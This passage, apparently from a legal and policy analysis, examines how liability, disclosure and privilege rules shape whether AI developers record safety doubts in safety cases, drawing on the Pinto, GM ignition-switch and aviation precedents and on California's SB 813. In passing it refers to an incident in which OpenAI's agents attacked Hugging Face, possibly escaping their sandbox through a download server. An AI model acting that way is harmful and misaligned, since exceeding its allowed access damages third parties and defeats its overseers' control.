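California has built much of its case against OpenAI on the company's own account of the attack. A lawyer advising another developer might conclude that frank documents mainly help the other side. That worry is greater for a safety case, because it records the developer's doubts before anyone knows which ones will matter. If an engineer writes, "We have not checked whether agents can reach the internet through the download server," and an agent later does so, the sentence is strong evidence that the developer foresaw the danger. If the engineer had only told a colleague, the claimant would have to prove this from people's memories.

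A recorded doubt does not prove negligence, but an engineer may still want it in writing when the company does not. A written warning protects the engineer, who can later show that they raised the problem, but it can also be used against the company. Engineers will therefore record some doubts even if the company's lawyers would rather they didn't, and a company that wants fewer on file has to train its staff not to write them down or discourage them from doing so.

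### Ways of keeping a doubt out of the record

| Response | Effect on safety | Effect on a later investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Softer wording, such as "condition" for "defect" | Senior readers may miss the urgency | Investigators find the entry but can't tell how worried its author was |
| Talking instead of writing | Those present can be frank, but people who join later never hear of the doubt | Investigators depend on memories |
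| Sending the doubt through lawyers | Fewer engineers see it | The company may claim privilege and refuse to hand it over |
| Not running the test | The danger stays unknown | Investigators can ask only why nobody looked |
| Listing every conceivable danger | Serious doubts get lost among trivial ones | The danger is on the list, but nothing shows that anyone took it seriously |

Not running the test is probably the worst of these for safety, because no one learns anything. Talking instead of writing things down does less damage at first, but it works badly in a large organisation. Before the Hugging Face attack, different teams at OpenAI knew about different warnings. Nothing public suggests that legal caution was the cause, but a company whose staff avoid written records should expect more gaps like this.

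### The incentive in numbers

Suppose a developer's engineers doubt that a safeguard works. There is a 2% chance of an incident that would cause $100 million of damage to outsiders. The developer pays all of it if it loses the resulting lawsuit and nothing if it wins, so that

expected liability = chance of incident × chance of losing × $100 million.

The probabilities in the table are invented.

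| Choice | Chance of incident | Chance of losing | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the doubt unrecorded and do nothing | 2% | 40% | $0.8 million |
| Record the doubt and ignore it | 2% | 70% | $1.4 million |
| Record the doubt and fix the safeguard | 1% | 30% | $0.3 million, plus the cost of the fix |

Compared with staying silent, recording and fixing the problem saves the developer $500,000 in liability, so the developer gains only if the fix costs less than that. But the fix also cuts the expected damage from $2 million to $1 million, so society gains if the fix costs less than $1 million. A $700,000 fix would therefore benefit society but leave the developer $200,000 worse off.

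Once the doubt is on file, the developer compares $1.4 million with $0.3 million plus the cost of the fix. It will pay up to $1.1 million for a fix, so it would make the $700,000 one. That gives everyone else a good reason to want doubts in writing, and it is also why a developer that cared only about money would prefer to leave them out.

Engineers usually notice a problem before anyone knows what it will cost to solve. Suppose they doubt a safeguard, and the fix is equally likely to cost $0.2 million or $2 million. If they record their doubt at once, the developer pays $0.5 million in the cheap case. In the expensive case it leaves the safeguard alone and faces $1.4 million, for an average of $0.95 million. Never recording the doubt costs $0.8 million. The cheapest policy is to discuss the doubt aloud, price the fix, and write the doubt down only if the fix is cheap, which costs $0.65 million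 on average. A hazard log kept this way would look excellent, with a remedy beside every entry, but it would omit the doubts the company had decided not to act on, which are the ones an investigator most needs to see.

A penalty for concealment could correct this. If a developer expected to pay a further $25 million after an incident for having hidden its doubt, hiding it would cost another 2% × $25 million = $0.5 million, bringing the total to $1.3 million. The developer would then pay for any fix costing up to $1 million. It would still be slightly better off hiding a doubt it did not intend to fix, unless it expected a penalty of at least $30 million.

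These figures are averages over all incidents, including those in which nobody discovers the concealment. If the authorities uncover one case in four, the penalty has to be $100 million to have the same effect as a $25 million penalty that is certain. Most of the penalties described earlier are far smaller. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation of SB 53 would add at most $20,000 to the expected cost of silence, 4% of what is needed, and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation would add at most $60,000. The European Union's maximum for a company with turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, so even a one-in-12 chance of paying it would be about enough. However, none of these laws punishes a company merely for failing to write down a doubt. The authorities would have to show that the company made a false statement or breached some other duty.

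Strict liability would solve the problem differently. The developer would pay $2 million on average if it did nothing and $1 million after the fix, whatever its documents contained. The developer would therefore make every worthwhile fix and, punitive damages aside, would have no reason to hide anything.

All of this assumes that a written doubt makes a developer much more likely to lose a lawsuit. The best-known experiments instead test the related question of how severely jurors punish a company that weighed lives against money.

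### Viscusi's mock jurors

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, ran two surveys of people eligible for jury service, with 489 participants in the first and 206 in the second. He published the first as *Corporate risk analysis* in 2000 and summarises both in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015). Each participant read one version of a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. A better design would have cost $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life saved. The company had kept the old design but had since changed its later models. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard jury instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

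| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the level of court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the regulator's figure at the time | No lower | $10 million |
| An analysis by a staff engineer that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
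| An analysis, with an explanation that similar studies had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the regulator's method fared worst, with a median award ten times that of the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million figure became an anchor, and that jurors felt they had to exceed it to make the company care more about safety. The last row is more encouraging, because a company that explained itself well did no worse than one that had made no calculation. The drop from 85% to 76% is weak evidence that it did better, since a nine-point difference could easily arise by chance with about 100 people in each group.

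Jury instructions may not solve the problem. In another experiment, Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow a set of model instructions on punitive damages.

MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the findings but argues that simulations of this kind can show that a bias exists but are a poor guide to its size in real trials. He also doubts Viscusi's proposal that hindsight explains the result, because every participant knew about the accident, while the company's reason for not spending the money varied. Jurors may instead think it wrong to trade lives for savings. If so, a rule that kept the analysis from them would be harder to defend than one that corrected a mistake, because it would override a moral judgment they were entitled to make.

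Viscusi's results are also hard to apply to safety cases. He had already settled that the company must pay compensation, so the results concern the size of the punishment and not the chance of losing. They can't be used to check whether the 70% in the model is realistic. Even in the version with no analysis, participants read that the company "thought there might be some risk" from the design. None of the five versions in the table describes a company that suspected no danger, so the results don't isolate the effect of recording a doubt. They do suggest that an author should be most careful when putting a price on deaths. An entry stating that nobody has tested a monitor on long tasks contains no such price, and jurors might react to it quite differently.

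### The Ford Pinto memorandum

Much of this anxiety comes from Ford's analysis of fuel fires in the early 1970s. Ford estimated that a design change costing $11 per vehicle would cost $137.5 million in total and bring $49.6 million in benefits, valuing each death by burning at $200,000. In *Grimshaw*, the Pinto case discussed earlier, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million.

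The best-known evidence of Ford's callousness over the Pinto is an analysis that Ford prepared because it expected a new federal safety regulation. According to the law professor Gary Schwartz's *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), on which Viscusi relies, the analysis concerned fires after rollovers, whereas Richard Grimshaw was injured in a Pinto that another car had hit from behind. Schwartz was disputing the popular account, in which Ford calculated that it was cheaper to let Pinto drivers die in fires. MacCoun repeats the substance of that account, writing that Ford rejected an $11 alteration to each Pinto even though it expected the change to prevent almost 200 deaths.

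Schwartz's correction does not clear Ford, because there was other evidence that its managers knew of the danger and of inexpensive ways to reduce it. The cost-benefit analysis was also poor. Ford based its $200,000 value of a life on what courts typically award a dead person's estate, which mainly reflects lost income rather than what people would pay to avoid being killed. With about 180 deaths at stake, the change would have been worth its cost at any value above roughly $690,000 per life. Viscusi cites a typical estimate of $7 million per life in 2000 prices, or about $1.8 million in 1973 prices.

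Another Ford case, *Ford Motor Co. v. Stubblefield* (1984), is a better example of a record that deserved to be damaging. A passenger had burned to death in a Mustang II after it was hit from behind. An internal memo on fuel-system safety recommended deferring improvements until 1976 to save $20.9 million. The jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages to deter Ford from delaying safety devices to protect its profits. The case fits the middle row of the model, where a danger is recorded and ignored, and jurors could be angry about that without misreading the memo.

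Viscusi describes several similar verdicts against American car makers. The largest came in 1999, when a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after six people suffered burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. Lawyers had shown the jury a 1973 memo in which the engineer Edward Ivey calculated that preventing all fuel-fed fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. According to the plaintiffs, moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59.

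These cases show that a risk analysis can badly hurt a company in court, but not how often it does. Viscusi chose controversial cases in which an analysis had featured, so companies whose records helped them win or settle cheaply are missing. Courts can also reduce or overturn awards. The trial judge cut the $4.8 billion to about $1.1 billion, and a Texas appeals court threw out a punitive award against Ford over a seat belt because the design was consistent with what the regulator had found acceptable. Executives probably remember the verdict better than the appeal, and even exaggerated fear affects what their staff write.

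### General Motors and the words to avoid

GM shows what this fear can look like inside a company. In February 2014, it told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that ignition switches in some of its cars could slip out of the "run" position, after which the engine would lose power and the airbags might not deploy in a crash. According to its chief executive, GM had estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million. GM at first attributed 13 deaths to the defect, but Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) gives a later total of 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

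NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) reproduces training slides that GM showed to engineers in January 2008. One slide lists words to avoid in reports and presentations. Engineers don't need some of these words, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also includes "safety", "defect", "dangerous", "serious" and "problem". Another slide suggests replacing "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design".

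Some of the advice was sound. The slides recommend writing "visible crack 25mm long" instead of "failed", and an investigator would learn more from the measurement. They also tell staff to make sure that identified risks are "addressed and closed out". The advice on "defect" and "safety" is harder to defend, because American law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. Engineers who describe a stalled engine as a condition that does not perform to design make it easier for a committee to avoid that determination. GM staff classified the ignition switch as a matter of customer "convenience".

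The slides leave little doubt that GM gave its engineers the guidance partly because memos can be used in court. They quote a DaimlerChrysler memo that a claimant's lawyers had introduced at trial, in which a manager feared that a survey would lend "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". They also quote a Ford engineer's recommendation to repair vehicles already on the road.

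It is much less certain that the guidance delayed the recall. Viscusi hypothesizes that past verdicts helped create GM's lax safety culture, but says the causal link is not known. The lawyer Anton Valukas, who investigated the recall for GM's board, found mixed evidence. According to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Valukas called this belief an urban myth, but even a false belief can leave investigators without notes. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that a few staff also suggested a fear of retaliation.

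Other findings are unrelated to caution about documents. For years the engineers did not understand how the switch could disable the airbags. GM's own files contained a 2007 police report that suggested the connection, but the lawyers and engineers working on the airbag cases did not learn of it until 2014. Frank language would not have helped people who had not yet made the connection, though it might have led someone to look harder.

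In the settlement of May 2014, GM admitted that it had notified NHTSA too late and paid $35 million, then the maximum penalty for a related series of violations. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also sought to change how GM's engineers wrote, which is rare for an enforcement order. It required GM to encourage discussion of defects and their consequences, and to expressly disavow statements like those in the slides when training staff. Most of GM's obligations lasted three years, but these requirements have no end date.

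The fine was more than the $25 million in the model, but under that model it would have been enough only if GM had expected the authorities to uncover at least 71% of such failures. Viscusi thought a suitable penalty would be $9.1 million for each expected death, or $118 million for the 13 deaths then known. For 124 deaths, his method gives about $1.1 billion. Congress raised the maximum fine to $105 million in 2015.

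### Whether safety cases suit American law

Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, opposed bringing the offshore safety case to the United States after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, partly on practical grounds. A safety case is worth little unless someone reads it critically, and she thought Congress was unlikely to pay for enough people to do so. In *Lessons from the North Sea*, Steinzor (2011) notes that the American regulator had 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or about one for every 60. She also cites a British study that found alarming neglect of safety equipment in the North Sea, where the system was supposed to be working.

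Steinzor also objects to the secrecy of safety cases. In Britain, the company and the regulator see an offshore safety case, but workers' representatives see it only in limited circumstances. She considers this incompatible with American law, which relies on public rules that outsiders can help to enforce. In the magazine Hazards, she called safety cases "secret plans" and argued that the United States should instead require the best available fail-safe technology.

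Her argument implies an awkward choice for American developers. If they publish their safety cases, or expect claimants to obtain them through disclosure, the people writing them have a reason to be guarded. If the documents stay confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator has been too lenient. British companies also face disclosure in lawsuits, but a judge normally decides the case without a jury and punitive damages are rare, so a frank sentence is less likely to lead to huge damages.

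Steinzor did not persuade everyone. Hopkins notes in *Explaining "Safety Case"* that the presidential commission on the disaster recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. Steinzor's objection about inspectors also applies to almost any system of regulation, including one that mandates particular equipment. The conflict over secrecy is more specific to safety cases, and a larger budget would not remove it.

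### Bias without lawyers

Safety cases may be misleading even where nobody fears a lawsuit. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. Honest engineers are as prone to this confirmation bias as anyone. She proposes that engineers instead look for ways the system could become dangerous.

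Fear of liability should make staff franker in conversation than on paper, as some at GM apparently were when they stopped taking notes, whereas confirmation bias should leave them equally confident in both. The Nimrod case looks more like confirmation bias, because the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" was widespread and apparently sincere. But BAE Systems also knowingly hid from its customer the number of hazards it had not finished assessing, so commercial pressure produced some of the dishonesty.

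Protecting those who write safety cases from lawsuits would therefore solve only part of the problem. A developer that faced no legal risk might still be sincerely overconfident in its safety case. Appointing reviewers to attack the argument would help with that, but a legal department worried about liability would be especially reluctant to keep a record of their criticisms.

### What the law does about deliberate ignorance

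Following the advice to write less also carries legal risk. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company should have known, so a developer can't escape liability by choosing not to find out. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held makers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. Where the law requires actual knowledge, courts may treat wilful blindness as equivalent. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that wilful blindness requires believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately acting to avoid learning it.

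In the model, the chance of losing after staying silent was 40%. If judges and juries treated avoidable ignorance harshly enough to raise that chance to 65%, silence would cost $1.3 million, the same as with the $25 million penalty, and the developer would pay for every fix worth making. Silence is also hard to maintain. If ten people discussed a doubt, they can all testify, some will have mentioned it in messages, and one may become a whistleblower. A jury that hears about the doubt from such a witness, and then learns that the company told its staff not to write it down, may be harsher than one that reads it in a hazard log.

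This protection works best when someone has left a record of the decision not to look, such as the plan or budget that usually remains from a cancelled test. If nobody proposed the test, the claimant has no such record to use as evidence.

### The Michigan hospitals

The most encouraging evidence for candour comes from medicine, where hospitals had long feared that admitting mistakes would invite lawsuits. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began investigating errors and telling patients about them. They apologised and offered compensation when the care had been unreasonable, and defended themselves when it had not.

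*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) used records from 1995 to 2007 to compare the periods before and after full implementation of the program.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
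| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Claims fell by 36% and lawsuits by 65%. The hospitals' total liability costs per patient fell by about 59%. The larger fall in lawsuits is consistent with hospitals settling good claims before patients sued.

Kachalia and colleagues can't show that disclosure caused the improvement, because they studied one hospital system with no comparison group, and malpractice claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan at the same time. A later study of Massachusetts hospitals by Kachalia and other researchers (2018) included comparison hospitals and found more modest results. New claims and defence costs improved at some of the hospitals with similar programmes, and liability did not get worse at any of them. These results are decent evidence that candour need not be ruinous, but weaker evidence that it saves money.

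Hospitals also differ from AI developers in the claims they face. They handle many claims of moderate size from people they know, so they can learn from experience what a fair offer is. A developer might face one enormous claim from thousands of strangers. The Michigan programme also rewarded candour after an injury, whereas developers need to be candid when they write a safety case, before any injury has happened. A company could apologise readily after an incident and still discourage its engineers from recording doubts.

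### Evidence from AI developers

There is little direct evidence of this effect among AI developers. A proper test would compare internal safety documents from before and after a change in legal risk, but developers rarely release them. Most of the public evidence consists of allegations or comes from other areas of law.

The clearest example comes from a competition case against Google, which also develops frontier models. When Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, he criticised how far the company went to avoid creating a paper trail. It had trained employees to be careful about what they wrote, and many internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless someone chose to keep them. Engineers who learn these habits because of competition law may well apply them to safety, though Mehta made no finding that they did.

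In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had interfered with research into harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied it. California has alleged that OpenAI discouraged employees from raising concerns. That allegation is more relevant to safety cases, but no court has tested it.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published damaging details even though it already faced legal scrutiny from several states. This does not fit the simplest version of the theory that fear of liability makes companies less honest. OpenAI may have decided that investigators would obtain the facts anyway and that it was better to explain them first. That reasoning applies to an incident everyone knows about. An engineer with a private doubt about next month's training run has less reason to disclose it, because nobody will ask about it if nothing goes wrong.

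California's lawsuit could provide a rough test of whether legal risk makes developers less candid. If it does, OpenAI's incident reports after 16 November 2026 should include less about missed warnings and about who decided to continue than its August report did. Other things could also change the reports, such as OpenAI having fewer warnings to report or a court ordering fuller disclosure. Investigators with access to the hazard logs could run a more telling test by checking whether engineers still record unresolved doubts.

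## Rules on disclosure, privilege and safe harbours

Developers have less reason to leave doubts out of a safety case if nobody can use those doubts against them. But someone the system injures may be unable to prove a claim without them. Every rule below affects both problems, and most ease one while worsening the other.

### Obtaining a safety case in the United States

In a federal lawsuit, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure entitles each side to unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The safety case for the system that caused the harm would nearly always qualify, as would its earlier versions, the hazard log and reviewers' comments. However, a judge might refuse a request for every draft of every safety case the company has written.

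Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), federal courts have dismissed complaints that do not allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, usually before discovery. This makes it hard for victims to sue when they don't know whose agent did the damage. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know whom to sue until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. An attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena without suing first, as California's did with OpenAI.

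Developers are likely to object that a safety case contains trade secrets, or that its list of weaknesses would help attackers. Judges usually respond by limiting who may read the document, often to the claimant's lawyers and experts. The claimant can still use it to prove the claim, but other victims of the same fault may never learn of it. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids courts from using such orders to conceal a public hazard. Confidentiality orders may make engineers slightly franker, because competitors won't read what they write. They do little to reduce engineers' fear of juries, who may still see the most damaging passages at trial.

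Rule 37(e) covers electronic records that a company should have kept for a lawsuit it expected. If their loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the company, only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of the records. In *Epic v. Google* (2023), the judge told jurors they could infer that chats Google had failed to keep would have hurt its defence. In the Google search case, Judge Mehta criticised the same practice but imposed no sanction. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

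These sanctions protect claimants against the loss of a record, but they do not cover doubts that nobody wrote down or logs that a company deleted on schedule before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. They may even discourage honest drafting a little, since a company has more reason not to create a document it can't safely delete.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Courts in many European countries have traditionally given claimants much less access to a defendant's files. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes this for strict-liability claims over defective products, including software. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that the directive may also cover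 an older product if it is substantially modified or updated after that date, which could soon matter for AI models that developers update every few months.

Suppose an AI health app tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and she is injured. Under Article 9, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the chat history and a doctor's report. At her request, the court then requires the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which could include the part of the safety case on medical advice and the test results behind it. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which would help if the safety case is several hundred pages long.

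If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the app was defective. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains that claimants must otherwise prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 also requires the court to presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. Even after full disclosure, the court must presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

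The presumption of a defect does little to make developers disclose the most damaging documents. Suppose the safety case records that the app recommended dangerous doses in 4% of tests. That figure would be strong evidence of a defect if disclosed, and if the developer withholds it, the court presumes the defect anyway. The developer therefore loses little in this lawsuit by refusing, and keeps the figure from other patients and journalists. To deter this, national courts would need to impose their own penalties for disobeying the disclosure order.

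The directive's main advantage for honest drafting is that liability does not depend on fault, so a recorded doubt does less harm to the developer than in a negligence case. One exception is the development-risk defence, which lets a developer escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. An entry in the developer's own hazard log describing the defect would defeat this defence. Countries may depart from the defence, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that draft national laws already differ on it and on how much defendants must disclose.

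Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation, including for psychological harm, as Inside Privacy notes, but companies cannot. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market. Hugging Face could not have used these rules against OpenAI, because Hugging Face is a company and most of the attack came from a model that OpenAI used only internally.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but some may be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Until a country has implemented the directive, claimants there cannot enforce it directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law to fit it as far as they can.

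The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, and abandoned it in 2025. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the directive would have given claimants access to documentation on high-risk AI systems, and a court would have presumed that a provider had breached its duty of care if it disobeyed a disclosure order. Kierans and colleagues also point out that the AI Act opens developers' internal documentation to EU authorities, but not to claimants. A business harmed by another company's agent therefore still depends on national disclosure rules.

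### Lawyer-client privilege

Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied it to what employees had told their company's lawyers, but said that it does not cover the underlying facts. If an engineer seeking legal advice for the company told its lawyer that nobody had checked a download server, the company could keep that message out of court. But the engineer would still have to answer truthfully if a claimant's lawyer asked whether anyone had checked it.

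A safety case gets little protection from attorney-client privilege because its main purpose is to decide whether a system is safe enough. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held in *In re Grand Jury* (2021) that a communication with both legal and business purposes is privileged only if the legal purpose is the primary one. Copying a lawyer into an engineering discussion therefore does not by itself make the discussion privileged.

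A company is more likely to be able to withhold reports it writes after an incident, because the law also protects material prepared for litigation. But the protection often fails when the report has another purpose. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a widow asked for the railway's internal report on the collision that killed her husband. The House of Lords ordered the railway to produce it, because preventing another accident had been at least as important a purpose as preparing for a lawsuit. American courts have applied similar reasoning to computer security. After hackers stole data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers arranged for the security firm Mandiant to report on the breach. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, largely because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit.

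This privilege mainly benefits the company. It lets engineers speak frankly to a lawyer, but sharing the lawyer's advice widely can forfeit the protection, so the people who could fix the problem may never read that advice. Claimants can still obtain the facts, though they may first have to pay for a long dispute over which documents are privileged.

### Privileges for self-criticism and patient safety

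Some American courts have protected a company's candid evaluation of itself from disclosure even when no lawyer was involved. The idea dates from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court in Washington refused to let a malpractice claimant see the minutes of meetings where doctors had reviewed patients' care. Such a privilege would suit a hazard log well, because it would protect the doubts recorded there and engineers could still share them. It would also deprive claimants of some of the best evidence of what the developer foresaw.

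Other courts have refused to apply the self-critical analysis privilege to safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought the minutes of his ship's safety committee from before his accident. The appeals court held that the privilege did not protect them, because companies have other incentives to review safety, including avoiding lawsuits, and rarely expect routine reviews to stay confidential. The same reasoning applies to safety cases. In California's state courts, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, only legislation can create a privilege, and an appeals court rejected this one in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996).

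Privilege does little to encourage engineers to write candidly if they can't be sure it will apply. They have to decide what to write long before a judge rules on whether it is protected, and a cautious lawyer will tell them to assume it won't be.

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, which studies reports from many hospitals. Claimants generally can't obtain these analyses or use them in court. This privilege benefits hospitals directly, and future patients if hospitals learn from one another's mistakes. It doesn't cover medical records or other information that exists separately, so an injured patient can still use the chart to show what happened.

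AI developers could use a similar arrangement to share near misses. It would fit safety cases less well, because developers write them to make decisions, and a regulator may require them. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the 2005 Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. Any AI version would also need to exclude system logs from the privilege, because somebody attacked by an AI agent may have no other record of what it did, whereas a patient has a medical chart.

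### Safety improvements after an incident

Companies may also fear that fixing a problem will look like an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, claimants cannot use a safety measure that a company adopted after the injury to prove negligence or a product defect. The advisory committee's note to the rule quotes an English judge who in 1869 rejected the notion that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". Claimants can still use the measure for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

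In a federal negligence suit over the Hugging Face attack, a plaintiff therefore could not use the stronger monitoring that OpenAI introduced afterwards to prove that its monitoring in July was careless. The plaintiff could probably use OpenAI's account of what went wrong, because several federal appeals courts have held that the rule covers repairs but not the investigations that lead to them. California has a similar rule, but its courts, following *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), do not apply it to strict product liability.

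The rule excluding later repairs as evidence of fault benefits the company and anyone the repair protects. It does claimants little harm because they can usually prove by other means that a precaution was available. The rule works less well for a revised safety case. A court would probably exclude the new safeguards as evidence of fault, but it might admit a passage explaining why the old argument was wrong. A cautious developer could therefore change the argument without giving its reasons, and a later investigator would have to work them out.

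### Aviation's separation of investigation from blame

Aviation rules protect accident investigations but not the airline's or manufacturer's documents. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets out the accident investigation standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. It requires countries to keep proceedings about blame separate from safety investigations. It also restricts the release of witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and investigators' opinions, unless an authority decides that the benefits of releasing them outweigh the harm to future investigations.

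A US statute bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. In its regulations, the NTSB interprets this as covering the Board's own report, with its analysis and finding of probable cause, but not the factual reports of individual investigators. Claimants can use those factual reports, along with maintenance records and much of the physical evidence. They can also question investigators about facts, but not opinions, and hire experts to explain the facts to a jury. After the Guam crash, for example, a claimant could have used the records to prove that warnings were suppressed, but could not have read the jury the Board's conclusion that this had contributed to the crash.

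English courts are more willing than American courts to use official opinions. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), a case about a vintage biplane crash, the Court of Appeal allowed the dead passenger's family to rely on the whole accident report and left the trial judge to decide how much weight to give it. Researchers could compare how willingly witnesses cooperated with British investigators before and after that decision, to help show how much candour depends on a stricter rule like the American one.

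Everyone who flies benefits if witnesses speak freely, and claimants still have the evidence they need if they can afford experts. But the protection begins only after an accident, so it doesn't help an engineer deciding whether to record a doubt in a maintenance log, and it wouldn't help someone writing a safety case. AI also has no independent body like the NTSB, and the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack worked on OpenAI's terms.

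### California's SB 813

A safe harbour reduces a developer's liability in return for accepting outside scrutiny. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this the "carrot" and says immunity could, in principle, encourage companies to be fully open about their practices. California's SB 813 began as a strong version of this idea but lost its safe harbour before it became law.

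The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the bill's March 2025 draft. Under that draft, private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. If a certified model or application injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. A group of academics and civil-society experts supported the bill, arguing that independent experts could update standards as the technology changed and that clear rules would encourage adoption of AI.

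The committee's staff objected that immunity would discourage companies from looking for danger. A business using a certified model would be legally safer not knowing about a fault, because nobody could then show that it had caused harm intentionally. The staff also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take good standards into account, and that injured people should not lose their rights because a certifier had set poor ones.

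In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. This would have changed much less than the defence, because a claimant in a negligence case already has to prove a lack of care, and the presumption would have been rebutted by any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. It would also have been of little use against a strict-liability claim.

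By July 2026 the bill no longer contained either form of protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records a new clause on the legal weight of an audit, which remained in the Act that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to meet such a standard does not create liability on its own. The Act therefore affects the evidence in a lawsuit but gives no immunity, presumption or privilege, and a court would probably have admitted evidence of a serious audit anyway.

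The rest of the Act sets up a voluntary system. By 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations may charge developers market rates but cannot accept payment that depends on the result. Senator McNerney's office presents the law as California taking the lead on assessing AI's risks because the federal government is unable or unwilling to.

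The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill in August. It complained that the bill left unclear who would identify a standard and how a court would decide whether the standard applied. It also expected companies to buy audits mainly to protect themselves in court. It wanted the legislature to stop claimants from using the absence of an audit as independent proof of negligence, but the final Act contains no such provision.

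The clause is also weak because it refers only to the audit having taken place, not to what the auditor found. A developer could cite the audit in its defence even if the results were poor. But the claimant could request the full report through discovery, since the Act does not make it privileged. A developer might therefore choose a narrow audit that was unlikely to produce much written criticism.

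### A liability cap for documented safety

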